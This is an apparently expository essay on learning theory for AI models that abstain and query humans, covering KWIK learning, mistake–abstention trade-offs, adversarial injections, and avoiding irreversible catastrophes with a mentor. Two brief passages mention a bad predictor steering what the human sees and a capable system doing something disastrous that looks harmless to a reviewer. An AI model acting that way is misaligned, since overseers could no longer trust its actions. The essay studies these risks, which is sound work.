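Taylor and colleagues considered KWIK as a way for a classifier to notice when its training examples don't determine how to label a new case. In their version of the tank story, all the photographs of Soviet tanks are sunny and all the photographs of American tanks are cloudy. A KWIK learner would keep both "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness" as candidates. When it meets an American tank in sunshine, the two give different labels, so it asks, and the answer rules one out. The learner doesn't need new photographs to resemble the old ones, which matters if the other side starts disguising its tanks once the classifier is in use. But it does need "type of tank" to be among its candidates from the start.

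The learner may also have to predict a person's judgment. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, the true value for each image is the probability that a human would label it a cat. The learner loses the game if its prediction is off by more than ε. When it abstains, it sees one human label, which is like one toss of a coin with that probability. A learner that wins this game reliably predicts what people will say, including when they are wrong.

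Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a learner with 100 experts, which are programs that predict human answers. At least one expert is good. If all the experts with a good record so far agree to within ε, the learner gives their prediction. Otherwise it asks the human and scores each expert against the answer. If human answers were exact, this would be the enumeration algorithm, and the learner would ask at most 99 questions.

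Human answers vary, so one answer isn't enough to rule out a predictor. Li and colleagues' method for noisy answers compares two predictors by adding up each one's squared errors on the cases where they disagree, and eventually drops the one with the larger total. For two predictors, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, their formula allows about 4,600 questions, plus any that the predictors themselves need. Most of the 4,600 are for telling apart predictors that differ by little more than the tolerance. If one predicts 90% whenever the other predicts 10%, the same calculation gives 72 questions.

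The experts may also disagree at a moment when the system can't easily stop to ask. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* suggests predicting which questions will come up and asking about a disputed one beforehand. The search for disputed questions should be weak, because a powerful search could let a bad predictor influence what the human sees. *Active learning for opaque predictors* explains why finding such questions early would help. A bad hypothesis might differ from the intended one in only a few strategically chosen situations, but a human answer in any one of them would rule it out. The paper leaves open how to find those situations.

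Taylor and colleagues wrote that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of hypotheses and linear functions with few dimensions. Arbital makes the same point about experts and linear predictors. Taylor and colleagues also considered it a strong assumption that one of the hypotheses is right, and called for versions of KWIK that could handle classes as rich as neural networks. The hotel example suggests that better algorithms won't be enough, because even with unlimited computing power, a learner that must never make a mistake needs a million yes-or-no answers to learn 20 simple demands.

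MIRI also outlined a Bayesian variant, in which the learner starts with a probability distribution Q over possible labelling rules. The true distribution P is unknown, but Q contains a "grain of truth": for some number k, every rule f satisfies

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The aim is to do almost as well, on average over P, as a learner that knew P from the start. The condition helps because no event can be more than k times as likely under P as under Q. If k is 10, a learner that keeps its own estimate of the chance of a serious mistake below 0.1% keeps the true chance below 1%. The talk reported initial results suggesting that a learner could do fairly well in some settings while avoiding catastrophic behaviour.

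But a prior doesn't necessarily save many questions. Suppose the assistant considers all 1,024 cut-offs equally likely and requests again arrive in rising order. Each question it skips adds a 1-in-1,024 chance of a mistake. If its prior is exactly right and it is allowed a 1% chance of a mistake, it can skip ten of the 1,023 questions. If k is 10, it can skip one.

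## How many abstentions does it take to save a mistake?

On the scale with 1,023 steps, a learner that always guesses makes up to 10 mistakes, and one that must never err may have to ask 1,023 questions. Sayedi and colleagues studied the range in between by allowing the learner k mistakes and counting how often it has to say "I don't know". They changed one rule of KWIK so that the learner finds out the right answer in every round, even if it guessed. A wrong guess therefore also narrows down the candidates.

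### Allowing one mistake

With one mistake allowed, the learner keeps the usual list of candidates and counts how many are in the minority on each case. If the minority is smaller than √|H|, the learner predicts the majority's answer, and otherwise it asks for the correct one. For 1,024 cut-offs, the threshold is 32. Every question before the mistake removes at least 32 candidates, so there are at most 32 such questions. A wrong prediction leaves fewer than 32 candidates, and the learner then finishes with the enumeration algorithm, which removes at least one candidate per question. The total is at most 2√|H| = 64 questions.

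Applying the same idea repeatedly, Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner can master any finite class with at most k mistakes and

(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1))

"I don't know"s.

They also connect the problem to a well-known puzzle. You have two identical eggs, both of which you may break, and want to find the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a fall, in as few drops as possible. Once you are down to one egg, you have to go up a floor at a time, because if you skip a floor and the egg breaks, you won't know which floor was the limit. *Dinosaur Eggs* solves the puzzle by dropping the first egg from floor 14. If it breaks, you have 13 drops left for the 13 floors below. If it survives, you have one drop fewer, so the next gap must be one floor shorter. The next drops are from floors 27, 39, 50 and so on. t drops therefore cover t + (t − 1) + … + 1 = t(t + 1)/2 floors.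 Thirteen drops cover only 91 floors and fourteen cover 105, so 100 floors take fourteen drops.

Breaking the first egg is like making the one allowed mistake, because it leaves a short stretch that has to be checked one step at a time. The shrinking gaps also suggest a better learner, one that takes bigger risks while it still has many questions left. Sayedi and colleagues adjust the threshold after each case, which lowers the limit from 2√|H| to √(2|H|), or about 45 questions for 1,024 cut-offs.

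### The price of each mistake

For cut-offs, a short recursion gives the exact trade-off between abstentions and mistakes. Let f(A, k) be the largest number of cut-offs that the assistant can handle with at most A abstentions and k mistakes. If no mistakes are allowed, each abstention can end up removing only one cut-off, so f(A, 0) = A + 1. If no abstentions are allowed, f(0, k) = 2^(k+1) − 1, because with one more cut-off the bisecting adversary could force k + 1 mistakes.

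In all other situations, the assistant can choose between guessing and asking. Each case divides the candidates into two groups. Guessing with the larger group is safe if the smaller one has at most f(A, k − 1) members, since those are the candidates that remain after a wrong guess, with one mistake fewer to spend. Asking is safe if the larger group has at most f(A − 1, k) members. To defeat the assistant, an adversary therefore needs at least f(A, k − 1) + 1 candidates in one group and f(A − 1, k) + 1 in the other. The assistant can handle one candidate fewer than that total:

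f(A, k) = f(A − 1, k) + f(A, k − 1) + 1.

For one mistake, f(A, 1) = (A + 2)(A + 3)/2. The assistant can handle 990 cut-offs with 42 questions and 1,035 with 43, so it needs 43 questions for the 1,024 cut-offs used in the table.

| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed in the worst case | Extra questions compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
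| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 1 | 43 | 27 |
| 0 | 1,023 | 980 |

The assistant can avoid five of its ten mistakes by asking five questions. No learner could avoid more than one mistake per question, because replacing a question with a guess adds at most one mistake. Avoiding the next four mistakes takes 38 more questions, and avoiding the last one takes another 980.

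The worst case, one mistake and 43 questions, occurs when the person's cut-off is 43. The first request is at step 44, which 44 of the 1,024 cut-offs would stop. The assistant wrongly guesses "let through", and then has to ask about steps 1 to 43 in rising order. In the bisecting sequence that forced ten mistakes, the assistant asks only nine questions and makes one mistake. When requests arrive in rising order of risk, it behaves like the halving algorithm, asking nothing and making at most one mistake.

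This rule also limits how bad the mistake can be. The assistant guesses "let through" only if at most 44 remaining cut-offs would stop the action, so the action is at most 44 steps above the highest score the person is known to allow. A wrong guess can therefore overshoot the person's cut-off by at most 44 steps. The halving algorithm has no such safeguard and might let through an action at step 450 for a person who wants everything stopped.

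### Beyond cut-offs

The *extended Littlestone dimension* of Zhang and Chaudhuri gives the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any class in the realizable case. They start from Littlestone's tree of cases and mark one of the two branches below each case. If the learner guesses, the adversary contradicts it, as before. If the learner abstains, the adversary gives the answer on the marked branch. The learner therefore either makes a mistake or abstains in every round, and the adversary tries to make the game last as long as possible.

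For an allowance of k mistakes, the extended Littlestone dimension is the largest m for which there is a tree where every path with at most k learner mistakes is at least m rounds long. The adversary can then force a total of m mistakes and abstentions on any deterministic learner that keeps to its allowance. Zhang and Chaudhuri also give a learner whose total never exceeds m. Before each case, it calculates what the dimension would be after a wrong guess and after an abstention, and chooses whichever gives the smaller dimension. For 1,024 cut-offs and one allowed mistake, the dimension is 44, made up of the mistake and 43 abstentions.

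They prove that no finite class has a larger dimension than a set of cut-offs of the same size. Half of the recursion above shows why, since the assistant only counts candidates and never uses the fact that they are cut-offs. One mistake and 43 questions are therefore enough for any 1,024 hypotheses.

Some classes offer no gradual trade-off between mistakes and questions. With the guest who dislikes exactly one of 1,000 dishes, a learner needs 999 questions if it may not err and none if it may err once. Now suppose that the menu is endless and the guest dislikes at most three dishes. Zhang and Chaudhuri's result for this class implies that a learner allowed three mistakes never has to ask, but that no finite number of questions is enough for a learner allowed two. Once that learner has made both mistakes, it has to keep asking, because any new dish could be the third that the guest dislikes.

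Most choices depend on several features, and a practical learner can do well on them, within limits. Suppose hotels can have 20 possible flaws, such as street noise or a missing lift, and the person rejects any hotel with a flaw they mind. A guessing learner makes at most 20 mistakes. A learner that must never err may need to ask 184,756 questions, one for each hotel with exactly ten of the flaws. Even if the person has rejected every such hotel so far, they might still accept the next one, because they might mind only the ten flaws it lacks.

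Sayedi and colleagues' learner for this kind of problem sorts flaws into those the person minds, those that are harmless and those that are still unknown. It predicts a rejection if a hotel has a flaw the person minds, and acceptance if it has only harmless flaws. Otherwise, if the hotel has just one unknown flaw, the learner asks, and the answer settles that flaw. If there are two or more, it predicts a rejection. When this is wrong, all of those flaws must be harmless, so each mistake settles at least two of them. The learner therefore makes M ≤ 10 mistakes and asks at most 20 − 2M questions. All of its mistakes are cautious ones, in which it turns down a hotel the person would have accepted.

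A more elaborate version makes M ≤ 6 mistakes and asks at most 30 − 3M questions. As with cut-offs, the last few mistakes are the hardest to avoid. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013) showed in *Learning Disjunctions* that, with n possible flaws, a learner can reduce its mistakes to any fixed fraction of n by asking a number of questions proportional to n. But if the number of mistakes must grow more slowly than n/log n, the number of questions grows faster than any polynomial in n.

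### When nobody points out the mistakes

All of these learners find out when they have guessed wrong. A person who delegates decisions often won't notice a wrong one, and the learner then gets the right answer only by asking. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) studied this situation in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. Their main example is a small device, such as a smart speaker, that can classify a request itself or send it to an accurate but costly model on a server.

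They also drop the assumption that some rule in the class always gives the right answer. The rules may abstain, and the benchmark is the rule that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes over the whole sequence. The learner keeps every rule that it hasn't yet seen make a mistake. If those rules all agree, it does the same. If they disagree, it asks with a small probability p, and otherwise gives one of their answers.

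These random checks expose a bad rule after it has made about 1/p mistakes. If the assistant checks 1% of disputed cases over a million rounds, it asks at most about 10,000 more questions than the benchmark, and each wrong rule typically errs about 100 times before a check catches it. To cut this to 10 errors, the assistant has to check 10% of disputed cases, which may mean 100,000 questions.

For any μ between 0 and 1, the learner can keep its mistakes to order T^μ and its extra abstentions to order T^(1−μ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve both rates, even when the cases are random. Reducing mistakes by a factor of ten therefore requires about ten times as many extra abstentions, and neither number stays bounded as the horizon T grows. For fixed p, the bound on mistakes also grows in proportion to the number of rules N, so the method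 suits a short list of rules better than a long one.

### Ordinary cases mixed with adversarial ones

The worst-case counts above assume that an adversary chooses every case. On a continuous scale, such an adversary can force the learner past any finite limit on mistakes and abstentions. In practice, an adversary rarely chooses every case. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, proposed a model in which ordinary cases come at random from one fixed source, but an adversary may inject any number of others. The learner never finds out which cases are ordinary. The person's answers always fit some hypothesis in the class, including on injected cases.

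Mistakes count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only on ordinary cases, not injected ones. Goel and colleagues have in mind a doctor who sees symptoms outside their experience, or a self-driving car in unfamiliar weather, where handing over the decision is right and shouldn't be penalized. But someone still has to make those decisions, and the bounds in this model don't limit the number of abstentions on injected cases. If 10,000 cases are injected, a person may have to decide all 10,000.

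With cut-offs on a continuous scale, the assistant can abstain whenever a score falls in the gap between the highest score the person has allowed and the lowest they have stopped. It then never makes a mistake, and over T rounds it abstains on at most 2 ln T ordinary cases on average, or fewer than 28 in a million rounds. The chance that a new ordinary score falls in the gap shrinks as ordinary cases accumulate, as it did when all cases were random. The adversary can't reverse this, because the answers to injected cases can only narrow the gap.

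For some other classes, a learner has to risk a mistake to get a bound like this. Suppose the person accepts only scores within some band, which may be very narrow. Until the assistant finds the band, any score it hasn't seen could be acceptable, so an assistant that must never err may have to abstain on nearly every ordinary case. In one of Goel and colleagues' strategies, if a new score lies between two neighbouring scores with the same answer, the assistant predicts that answer. It can be wrong only once, when a score turns out to be inside the undiscovered band. It abstains on at most about 2 ln T ordinary cases, so the number of abstentions saved by accepting one mistake can grow without limit as T grows.

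Goel and colleagues give a general method for a learner that knows which requests ordinarily arrive and how often, but not how the person would answer them. For a class of VC dimension d, the learner makes at most about d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d ordinary cases on average. It measures its uncertainty by the chance that the remaining hypotheses could label k random ordinary cases in every possible way, starting with k = d. For each new case, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer. If both answers would leave it nearly as uncertain as before, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake always removes a substantial share of the uncertainty.

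The learner rarely abstains on ordinary cases because the hypotheses have VC dimension d, which means they cannot label any d + 1 cases in every way. If both answers to a new case left many groups of d cases that the hypotheses could label in every way, adding the new case to some of these groups would give d + 1 such cases. Once the uncertainty for k = d is tiny, the learner moves on to k = d − 1, and so on.

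Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, removed a factor of d from both limits by combining all values of k in one weighted sum. If ρₖ is the chance for k cases, the sum is

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d.

It starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, never falls below 1, and drops by at least a quarter with every mistake, so there can be at most d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3) mistakes. The designer chooses β, and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary cases is at most 2T/β. With a million rounds and β = T, the limit is 48 mistakes when d is 1 and 480 when d is 10. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary cases is at most two for either value of d. For cut-offs, most people would prefer the simpler assistant, which makes no mistakes and abstains up to 28 times.

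### When the learner doesn't know what is ordinary

An assistant that starts work for a new person doesn't know which requests are typical, and it can't find out by counting them, because some may be injected. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, February 2026) proves that, for one class of VC dimension 1, every learner without this knowledge has a total of mistakes plus abstentions on ordinary cases that is at least on the order of √T.

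Their class is like a music catalogue with 1,000 genres, each with 1,000 subgenres, each of which divides again, down through 1,000 levels. The person likes exactly one genre, one of its subgenres, one subdivision of that, and so on, and nothing else. The VC dimension is 1 because no two entries can get all four combinations of answers. The person can't like an entry without liking any broader entry that contains it, and can't like two entries if neither contains the other.

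Suppose a million rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In the first block, the learner sees random genres. In the second, it sees random subgenres of the genre the person likes, and each later block goes one level further down the catalogue. One block, chosen at random, comes from the ordinary source, and the adversary injects all the others. The learner can't tell from the sequence which block is ordinary, so each abstention has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling in that block and counting.

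Guessing is no better than abstaining. When an entry appears for the first time and the learner hasn't yet seen the one the person likes at that level, the guess "doesn't like it" is wrong with probability at least 1 in 1,000. The learner therefore loses at least 0.001 on average in each of these rounds, whether it guesses or abstains, and there are about 430,000 of them. Its expected mistakes and counted abstentions add up to about 430, even if it knows exactly how the adversary works. What it learns in one block doesn't help in the next, because knowing which genre the person likes gives no information about which subgenre they like.

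Yu and Blanchard (2026) showed in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces either T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected abstentions on ordinary cases over T rounds. Over a million rounds, a learner that guarantees fewer than 31 expected mistakes can be forced to make at least 500 such abstentions in expectation, and one that guarantees fewer than 3 at least 5,000.

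Yu and Blanchard also gave the first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the source, but its combined error was of order T^(3/4). In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues gave a learner that makes order T^α mistakes and abstains on order d · T^(1−α) ordinary cases, and proved that no learner can improve on this for all classes of VC dimension d. These are worst-case results for a given VC dimension, and individual classes can be far easier. Cut-offs also have a VC dimension of 1, yet the assistant made no mistakes and abstained about 28 times without knowing the source.

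The new learner looks for groups of past cases whose answers it couldn't have worked out from all its other past cases, and gives each group a weight. It uses these groups rather than an estimate of what is typical because an adversary could distort any estimate by injecting thousands of copies of one case. Each mistake reduces the total weight by at least a quarter, which limits the number of mistakes. The number of abstentions is limited because ordinary cases arrive in random order. Only a few of them would make the learner abstain if they came last, and the newest ordinary case is no more likely than any earlier one to be among those few.

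This argument requires the adversary to choose its injections in advance. An assistant's decisions may affect what people ask next, and to cover that case the theorem has to let the adversary react to the learner. Yu and Blanchard left open whether any learner can handle such an adversary for every class of finite VC dimension. Both papers have positive results for linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and output yes if the total passes a threshold. But the limits in Blanchard and colleagues' version contain a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T for p features and T rounds. With ten features and a million rounds, that is about 50 billion before multiplying by any constant, so for now the result only describes how errors grow over extremely long horizons.

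Montasser gives much smaller limits for linear classifiers against such an adversary, and also allows answers that fit no hypothesis. His learner uses *brackets*, pairs of rules that enclose a hypothesis from both sides. For a cut-off of 400, one bracket is the pair of cut-offs 390 and 410. An adviser based on this bracket lets through scores up to 390, stops scores above 410 and abstains in between, so it makes only mistakes that the cut-off of 400 would also make. The learner builds a set of such advisers from past cases and follows one at random in each round, giving less weight to those that have erred. As more cases come in, it starts again with narrower brackets.

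When the answers fit some hypothesis, mistakes and counted abstentions over T rounds are both of order √T, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class. When the answers are arbitrary, the learner's mistakes exceed those of the best hypothesis by order T^(2/3), and its abstentions on ordinary cases are of the same order. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The method needs a class that a moderate number of brackets can cover. Linear classifiers and some neural networks meet this condition, but some classes with a VC dimension of only 2 do not.

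### Abstaining at a price

So far, mistakes and abstentions have had separate limits. If each carries a penalty instead, the learner can minimise the total penalty, which helps most when the person's answers are noisy. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.45 for an abstention, slightly less than the average penalty of 0.5 for guessing by coin toss.

The proof that regret of order √T is unavoidable in the agnostic setting uses a person whose answers are coin tosses. Over 10,000 rounds, any learner that always guesses makes 5,000 mistakes on average, while the better of "always stop" and "always let through" makes about 4,960. If each abstention counts as 0.45 of a mistake, a learner that abstains in every round has a total loss of 4,500, which is lower than both, so the proof no longer works when the learner may abstain. Gangrade and colleagues cite a result by Neu and Zhivotovskiy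 that a learner with penalized abstention can keep its regret below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, as long as the benchmark may not abstain.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar improvement for a problem closer to value learning. A learner uses records of n past patients to choose a rule for assigning one of two treatments to future patients. Each record shows only the result of the treatment the patient received. Without abstention, the learner's average loss per patient, compared with the best rule in its class, is of order 1/√n in the worst case. If the learner may abstain, and receives the average value of the two treatments plus a small bonus p whenever it does, the loss falls to order 1/(pn), ignoring a logarithm and factors that depend on the class and the data.

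Without abstention, the gaps that cause the most loss are around 1/√n, as with the email summaries. These are close calls, where the n records are barely enough to show which treatment is better. But if two treatments differ in value by Δ, their average is only Δ/2 below the better one, so when Δ is less than 2p, the bonus p makes abstaining worth more than the better treatment. Close calls then cause no loss, and larger gaps are easier to detect. Sawarni and colleagues call the bonus a "synthetic" margin because it has the same effect as a guarantee that the treatments differ by a clear amount.

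Their learner uses half of the records to find the rule that seems best and all the rules that do nearly as well. It then changes each of these rules to abstain wherever it disagrees with the apparent best one, and uses the other half of the records to choose among the changed rules. It doesn't have to estimate the gaps. With a bonus p of 0.05 and 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/(pn) is 0.002. With a million records, they are 0.001 and 0.00002. Ignoring constants, the faster rate, 1/(pn), starts to help once n exceeds 1/p², which is 400 here.

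If abstaining is worth no more than choosing a treatment at random, the bonus p is zero and the guarantee returns to order 1/√n. An assistant that hands a decision to a person earns a bonus only if the person's choice beats a random one by more than the effort of making it. This is plausible for a medical treatment, but less so for the style of an email summary.

The choice of benchmark also matters. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) compares the learner with rules that may also abstain, and the learner doesn't see the right answer when it abstains. The paper's regret guarantee against an adversary is still of order √T, or about 4,100 for 1,024 rules, a million rounds and a loss of 0.45 per abstention. Abstaining on coin tosses no longer gives the learner an advantage, since the best rule can do the same. The close calls are now between answering and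 abstaining. If the person says "stop" about 55% of the time, always answering "stop" has an average loss of about 0.45 per round, the same as abstaining, and the learner must answer many times to find out which has the slightly lower loss.

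## What if a single mistake cannot be undone?

All the bounds so far assume the learner can carry on after a mistake. It loses some value, adjusts its beliefs and starts the next round in the same position as before. But an assistant that deletes the only copy of a person's photographs, or sends their savings to a fraudster, cannot make up for it later. A small average loss then offers little reassurance, and trial and error, the usual way of learning, becomes the main danger.

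### Traps

A *trap* is a state that, once the agent reaches it, makes regret grow in proportion to the horizon. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, the agent earns 1 in every round as long as it takes action a. If it takes action b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In another environment, the two actions are swapped.

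An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no evidence before its first action, and the evidence it gets afterwards is useless because it can't undo that action. If it starts with action a, it loses everything in the second environment. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a million on average over a million rounds in either environment. The two-point argument about email summaries is similar, but there the assistant could use a poor style for a few mornings and then switch.

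Theorists usually avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Others reset the agent at the start of each episode. Still others judge the agent only from its current position, so past mistakes don't count. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines one such standard, asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best achievable from its current position. Once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so it meets this standard.

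Cohen and colleagues prove that agents which meet a strong version of this standard in every computable environment tend to end up ruined. The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a position where its reward stays near the maximum forever. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

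The reason is that such an agent can never rule out that some course of action it has neglected has just started to give good results, so it has to try everything infinitely often. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000.

The agent therefore needs some way to find out about an action without taking it.

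### Making the mistakes in rehearsal

One way to avoid such a mistake is to let the agent practise on invented cases. In the 2016 *learning with catastrophes* model, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which leaves a transcript of what it saw and did. A judge can decide whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic, and the agent fails completely if it produces even one catastrophic transcript in the real world. The agent can consult the judge as often as it likes before an episode but not during one, because real decisions often leave no time for that.

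This demands less than KWIK learning, which allows no errors at all. The agent may still make small mistakes, such as booking a mediocre hotel. Its performance has two measures, the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and the total reward it earns if it doesn't. The benchmark is the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible, so the agent doesn't have to handle absurd scenarios.

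If the judge can be consulted freely, a simple method works. Before each episode, we search every possible environment for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. If we find one, we train the agent on that failure and search again. The search can succeed only about as often as the agent would have made catastrophic mistakes while learning, so a mistake bound now limits the number of hypothetical catastrophes.

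In this model, the assistant with 1,024 possible cut-offs can make up its own cases, so it can bisect the scale and identify the person's cut-off in ten answers before any real request arrives. A KWIK learner might need 1,023 answers because it has to wait for cases to arrive.

Most problems have too many possibilities to search exhaustively. An episode with 100 yes-or-no observations can unfold in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a second system that simulates the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The agent starts real work once this adversary has failed many times in a row, which is reassuring only if the adversary is more likely to expose weak spots than the real world is. The judge also has to recognise a catastrophe from a written description. A capable system may do something disastrous that looks harmless to a human reader,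 in which case the judge would need help from other AI systems.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that learns without rehearsal and can ask a mentor only about its current case. They define an action's payoff as the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is then the product of the payoffs, and the agent tries to maximise that product instead of the usual sum.

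Suppose an agent takes a 0.1% risk of a fatal mistake in each of 10,000 rounds, while its mentor takes none. The average regret per round is 0.001, which would be excellent by the standards of the earlier sections. But the agent's chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole horizon of T rounds minus the agent's. It can't exceed 1, so a bound that grows with T, even slowly, is eventually too weak to rule anything out. Plaut and colleagues want regret to go to zero as T grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds. Total regret can shrink over a longer horizon because the agent knows T in advance and is more careful when T is larger.

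The agent never observes a payoff. People can see whether a car crashed, but not whether the manoeuvre had a 1% or a 0.01% chance of causing a crash. The agent learns only what the mentor does when it asks for help. A guarantee relative to the mentor is only as good as the mentor. A mentor who takes a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

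The agent also needs some reason to think one answer is relevant to the next case. Plaut and colleagues describe each case by n numbers, making it a point in n-dimensional space, and assume *local generalization*: if the agent copies what the mentor did in an earlier case instead of doing what the mentor would do now, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases. A treatment that was right for one patient is then almost as safe for a nearly identical one.

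### Why a small number of questions is not enough

Local generalization alone isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret goes to 1, so on some problems the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

In this construction, each case is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. An adversary divides the range into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which action is right there. The right action carries no risk of catastrophe. The wrong one is safe at the edges of the section but becomes riskier towards the middle, where the chance of catastrophe reaches L/(2f). Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization.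 An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

Suppose L = 1, there are a million rounds, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. If the adversary makes 2,000 sections, each comes up about 500 times. The agent can learn the right action in at most half of them. In the other 1,000 it can only guess, so it acts wrongly in about 250,000 rounds, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 8,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e⁻³¹, less than one in a trillion. With ten times as many questions and sections, the chance is still only around 5%.

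The adversary can't use too many sections. If there were as many sections as rounds, the wrong action would carry an average risk of only 1 in 4 million, and even an agent that was wrong every time would have about a 78% chance of surviving. The adversary needs more sections than the agent has questions but far fewer than there are rounds. Such a number always exists for long enough horizons if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approaches zero as the horizon grows.

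The mentor's policy in this construction becomes more complicated as the horizon grows, because it has to match an independent coin toss in every section. The class of possible policies has VC dimension f. This suggests avoiding the problem by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a class of limited complexity.

### Asking about unfamiliar cases

With that extra assumption, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves both aims. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Either this class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the adversary must draw each case from a distribution that isn't too concentrated in any one region.

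The algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard method that gives each candidate policy a weight, follows one at random in proportion to the weights, and lowers the weight of those that have disagreed with the mentor. The agent gets feedback only when it asks, so each round it queries the mentor with a fixed probability to update the weights. This limits the number of rounds in which the agent proposes a wrong action.

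The second part limits how much harm a wrong proposal can do. Before acting, the agent looks for the nearest earlier case in which it asked and the mentor took the action that Hedge now proposes. If that case is further away than some threshold, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts, and by local generalization even a wrong action can be at most slightly more dangerous than the mentor's.

The designer sets the random query rate and the distance threshold based on the horizon T. The expected number of queries is then of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table gives the main terms for a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of the policy class.

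| Numbers describing each case (n) | Queries | Wrong actions | Extra risk per wrong action | Total extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

With one dimension the result is respectable, though a person would still have to answer 100,000 queries, or one request in ten. Most of these are the random checks, and only about 10,000 are about unfamiliar cases.

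With ten dimensions, the guarantee has almost no content. The agent asks in 72% of rounds, and the bound still allows it to be 52 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so with the omitted factors the bound would exceed 1. Covering a ten-dimensional space with nearby examples takes a huge number of them, so the agent has to accept a loose idea of "nearby". Ten numbers is also a small description of a medical patient or a financial decision.

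The algorithm would also be very slow. For a class with Littlestone dimension 10 and a million rounds, the list of policies that Hedge has to weigh could contain about 10⁵⁴ entries.

Cut-offs on a continuous scale have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so this theorem doesn't cover them when an adversary picks the cases. Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm for that situation. The agent divides the scale into short intervals, asks the first time a case falls in each one, and reuses the answer for later cases there. After a certain number of cases have fallen in an interval, the agent splits it in two and asks again in each half.

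Only the interval that contains the person's cut-off can produce wrong actions. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the agent starts with 20,000 equal intervals, splitting each in half after 50 cases fall in it. The first 50 cases in the interval around the cut-off add a risk of at most 50 × 0.00005 = 0.0025. This bound halves with each further 50 cases, because the interval is half as long. Over a million rounds, the total risk is at most 0.005 and the agent asks at most 100,000 questions. These figures include all constants. The paper leaves open whether some algorithm works for every class of finite VC dimension against a full adversary.

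These results depend heavily on local generalization. Without it, a single wrong action may make catastrophe certain, and the agent then fails even with simple classes and random cases. Plaut and colleagues show this with a mentor who takes a special action only when the case falls in one narrow band. If there are about 32,000 possible bands and the agent can ask 1,000 questions over a million rounds, it has about a 3% chance of finding the right band by asking. Otherwise it will almost certainly meet a case in that band, take the ordinary action and fail.

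### When an action changes what comes next

In the model above, the agent's actions may influence which cases it meets, but the mentor is judged on the same cases. If the agent drives into a swamp, it is compared with a mentor who is also in the swamp, so the payoff has to capture the harm of getting there. Plaut and colleagues left open whether, in an environment with traps and no resets, an agent could also earn nearly as much reward as a mentor who chooses every action from the start.

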